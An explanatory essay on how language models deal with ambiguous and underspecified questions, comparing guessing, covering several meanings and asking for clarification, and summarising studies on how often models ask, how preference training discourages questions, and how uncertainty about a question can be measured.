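### One question, three responses

A model can guess and reply "16 November 2001". This is the shortest response and probably the right one for most people, but someone asking about the premiere gets the wrong date and no sign that there is another.

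A model can also cover both meanings by giving the date of the London premiere and then the date of the general release. Everyone gets the right date, and the sentence is only slightly longer. Min and colleagues designed their task around this response because it gives a complete answer at once. Covering every meaning works badly when there are many. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, mention the question "Who was the president?", and a full reply would have to list every country and period.

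The model can also ask whether the user means the premiere or the general release. Every user then has to wait for another turn, including those who would have been happy with the guess. Someone who didn't know there was a separate premiere also has to work out which date they want. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) still prefers this response because the user's reply identifies the intended meaning. It provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question.

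A model should ask when guessing would annoy users more, on average, than a clarifying question. If a share p of users have the most common meaning in mind, the average annoyance from guessing that meaning is (1 − p) times the annoyance of a wrong answer. Suppose a wrong date is ten times as annoying as a clarifying question. If 95% of users want the cinema date, guessing is half as annoying as asking on average, so the model should guess. If only 60% want it, guessing is four times as annoying, so the model should ask. A wrong guess is worse when the output is a long report or a change to a program, so the model should ask more readily in those cases.

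*AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models hold back when they should, is stricter. It counts a single answer without a disclaimer as a failure whenever the question is ambiguous, even if almost everyone would mean the same thing by it.

### How common the problem is

Min and colleagues had workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. In the parts of the dataset that two workers and a checker covered, over half the questions had more than one answer. The most common cause was an unclear reference to an event, as in the Harry Potter question. Many of the ambiguities became apparent only after the workers had read at least one Wikipedia page, so the people asking were probably unaware of them.

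Ambiguity also affects tests that treat each question as having one answer. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) uses a language model to classify test questions, and labels about 16% of those in TriviaQA and over half of those in FRAMES as underspecified. Accuracy improved after the researchers rewrote these questions to be specific, so some answers graded as wrong may be right for a different meaning. Post-training that removes "wrong" outputs on such questions may also remove meanings that some users had in mind.

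A request can also be clear but lack a fact that the answer depends on, as when someone asks for a child's medicine dose without giving the child's weight. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses "underspecified" only for such requests. It argues that they are harder to detect than ambiguous ones, because they have no competing meanings and a model can fill in a typical value without saying so. Most of the studies below use "underspecified" for both kinds of request.

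### How often assistants ask

Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions from the AmbigQA data, 575 of them ambiguous. The models were GPT-4.1 and older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. When the prompt asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly labelled roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the prompt just asked the question, they answered over 95% of the time in most cases. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, on up to about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made all the models less likely to ask.

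Su and Cardie conclude that the models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. This probably overstates the models' ability to recognise it, because many also labelled a large share of the clear questions as ambiguous. A model that randomly labelled 65% of all questions as ambiguous would correctly label about 65% of the ambiguous ones.

Newer models ask for clarification more often when a question is obviously incomplete. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version without its main subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

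The five models asked for clarification, or occasionally declined to answer, on 33.7% of the incomplete questions, at similar rates. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information. Words such as "I think" or "might" appeared in 27.3% of the wrong answers to incomplete questions, not significantly more than the 22.3% for complete ones.

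The 52.0% is a rough guide to how often a silent guess fails a real user. Sadi and colleagues marked each guess against the answer to the original question, so "Apache" counted as right and every other tribe as wrong, although nothing in the shortened question pointed to Geronimo. They also told the models to answer concisely, which probably discouraged questions.

Their scoring also shows how accuracy tests can penalize a model for asking. The raters at first marked 238 replies to incomplete questions as answers, mostly wrong ones, although these replies only asked for the missing information or declined to answer. The researchers corrected the labels after an audit.

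A wrong guess does more harm in research tasks. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied three deep research agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. Such agents search the web over many steps and write long reports with sources. The researchers removed details such as the period, the population or a technical term from benchmark questions, then graded each report against the complete question. The reports met significantly fewer of the original requirements, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. A user could therefore check every source and still not notice that the report addresses a slightly different question. The agents often failed to recognise that details were missing, and even when they recognised it, they often went ahead without asking.

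*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) finds the same tendency in logs of real conversations. Assistants asked for clarification significantly less often than users had to correct a misunderstanding.

### Why training discourages questions, and how it can encourage them

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) examines preference training as a possible cause. The researchers had a Mistral model, including copies saved during training, write the supporter's next turn in recorded emotional-support conversations, and compared its use of clarifying questions with the real supporter's. Supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect on agreement with the human supporters, but agreement fell during preference training with DPO. In the preference data, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

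There is little evidence on clarifying questions in particular. Human supporters asked them in about 3% of turns. The fully trained DPO model asked them in 0.93% of turns and the version with fine-tuning alone in 0.47%, but the DPO model's questions matched the human ones slightly less well. Both differences are smaller than their margins of error.

The preference data do suggest a plausible mechanism. A judge comparing single replies sees an answer next to a clarifying question that hasn't yet led to one, and will often prefer the answer. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) instead judges a question by the answer it leads to after the user replies. Models trained this way did better than models trained on single-reply preferences.

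Other kinds of training can also teach a model to ask. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model has to work out which object a user is referring to in a dialogue. Before fine-tuning, the assistant's questions were mostly offers to add an item to the cart or help with something else. After supervised fine-tuning on examples from a program that could determine when a question was necessary, the model asked in every ambiguous case and in none of the clear ones.

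In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), a Qwen model scored 0.50 on open-ended writing tasks before training, 0.46 after fine-tuning on example conversations and 0.65 after reinforcement learning. One possible reason fine-tuning didn't help is that a writing request, unlike a dialogue about a few objects, has no definite list of possible meanings to learn from.

Training can also teach a model to cover several meanings, but the result depends heavily on the mix of examples. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) used three ambiguous training questions for every clear one, and the model covered every meaning for 61.0% of ambiguous questions on one test and 74.1% on another. Without this ratio, those shares fell to 15.5% and 9.2%. An assistant trained mostly on clear questions may therefore guess one meaning even when a question is ambiguous.

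*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) uses a similar approach for questions about values, which have one meaning but several defensible answers. The reward rises with the number of human viewpoints a single response includes and falls if the response repeats itself. This directly trains the model to give the "both" answers that became more common in Llama 2's chat version.

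Asking clarifying questions can also make users check the response less carefully. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports a study in which some participants answered clarifying questions before they received a response. These participants were more satisfied and thought the response fitted their needs better, but they spent less time checking it and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke one of their requirements. They were especially likely to accept a faulty paragraph if it related to a question they had answered.

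### Separating doubt about the question from doubt about the answer

A model that is about to guess needs some sign that the question has several meanings. Variation between samples is an obvious candidate, but different answers can also mean that the model doesn't know. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate the two in three steps:

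1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, such as "at the premiere" and "in cinemas".
2. The model under test answers each clarified question ten times, and a language model groups answers that mean the same thing.
3. The researchers pool all the answers and split the entropy of the pool.

The split has the same form as the one for interpretations, with a clarification C in place of Z:

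H(Y|x) = I(Y;C|x) + H(Y|C,x).

I(Y;C|x) is the doubt about the question, and it is high when different clarifications lead to different answers. H(Y|C,x) is the doubt about the answer that remains after clarification. If a model always gives 4 November for the premiere and 16 November for the cinema release, and the two clarifications are equally likely, the total doubt is 1 bit, all of it about the question. If a model splits its answers evenly between two dates for a clear question, the total is also 1 bit, but all of it is about the answer.

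Hou and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5 with 200 AmbigQA questions. They measured how well each score separated ambiguous questions from clear ones, on a scale where random guessing gets 50 out of 100. The entropy of the model's ordinary samples scored 54.9, and the method's measure of doubt about the question scored 71.7. That rose to 89.8 with clarifications written by people, so much of the remaining error came from clarifications that missed the real ambiguity.

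Ordinary samples are a poor signal of ambiguity because post-trained models often settle on one meaning every time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) had coding models write ten programs for each of a set of deliberately incomplete tasks. The programs disagreed 2.79 times as often as those for the complete tasks. Yet for 50.3% to 73.0% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and the test, all ten programs behaved the same way. Comparing samples therefore did not reveal that those tasks were incomplete, as with the uniform Qwen3 answers in Liu's study. Some of the tasks may still have had one obvious meaning, in which case agreement is harmless.

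Hou's method avoids this problem by supplying the meanings from outside, so it doesn't measure which meanings a model chooses by itself when it gets the question alone.

### What the model assumes and what users mean

*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this for base and post-trained models. The researchers had Qwen models translate ambiguous Chinese phrases into English 50 times each and grouped the translations by meaning. The table gives the share of translations with each of the two main meanings. The rest had other meanings or were poor translations.

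| Meaning given to the phrase | Qwen3-8B base | Qwen3-8B post-trained | Qwen3-14B base | Qwen3-14B post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The cat that protects its owner" | 36% | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| "Protect the owner's cat" | 46% | 0% | 86% | 100% |
| "Fully enclosed package" | 62% | 100% | 24% | 96% |
| "All sealed packages" | 26% | 0% | 70% | 4% |

The post-trained models nearly always chose a single meaning, but not always the one the base model favoured. After post-training, the 14-billion-parameter model reversed its preference in the packages example. The two post-trained models gave opposite translations of the phrase about the cat, each in all 50 samples. Whichever meaning the writer intended, one model would have been wrong every time without showing any doubt.

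Mo and colleagues picked these examples, and the averages are less dramatic. Before post-training, Qwen3-8B's average entropy over groups of translations was 1.32 for ambiguous sentences and 1.07 for clear ones. Afterwards, it was 0.41 and 0.31. Most of the base model's variety therefore did not come from ambiguity. The extra entropy for ambiguous sentences fell from 0.25 to 0.10, which suggests that post-training also removed real differences in meaning.

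Mo and colleagues have no data on what the writers of such sentences mean, though other studies fill part of this gap. *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023) compares models' probabilities for each meaning with human readers' judgements. The readers' choices varied with the words in the sentence, while one model gave nearly every sentence of the same type the same extreme probability. But readers may not choose the meaning that writers of such sentences intend, and the study does not compare a base model with its post-trained version.

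*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) compares OpenAI's base models, its models trained on human feedback, and people. The models and people had to work out from examples which feature of a sentence determined its label, such as whether it mentioned an animal or an outdoor place. The largest feedback-trained models matched or beat the people, and the base models did worse. This is evidence that post-training can help a model find the intended meaning. But the researchers chose the intended feature at random, so the results can't show whether a model's default guess matches what most users want.

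No published study appears to compare how often a base model picks each meaning of a question with how often users intend it. The comparison would need questions that many people ask in the same words, such as common search queries, and a short survey asking each person which meaning they had in mind. Researchers would then draw at least a hundred answers per question from a base model and its post-trained version, discard any quizzes and threads the base model writes instead of answers, and sort the rest by meaning.

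A model that has to guess in a single reply does best by always choosing the most common meaning, rather than by matching the proportions of users who intend each one. Suppose that 95% of people who ask about the Harry Potter film want the cinema date, and that a base model gives that date 60% of the time and the premiere date 40% of the time. Users then get the date they want 59% of the time, against 95% from a model that always gives the cinema date. If users were evenly divided, both models would be right half the time.

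The spread of meanings is still useful because it shows when a guess is risky. The survey would show whether the base model's proportions follow how often users intend each meaning or only how often each appears in web documents. Tests of the post-trained model would check whether the meaning it usually picks is the most common one among users, and whether it covers several meanings or asks for clarification when users are divided.
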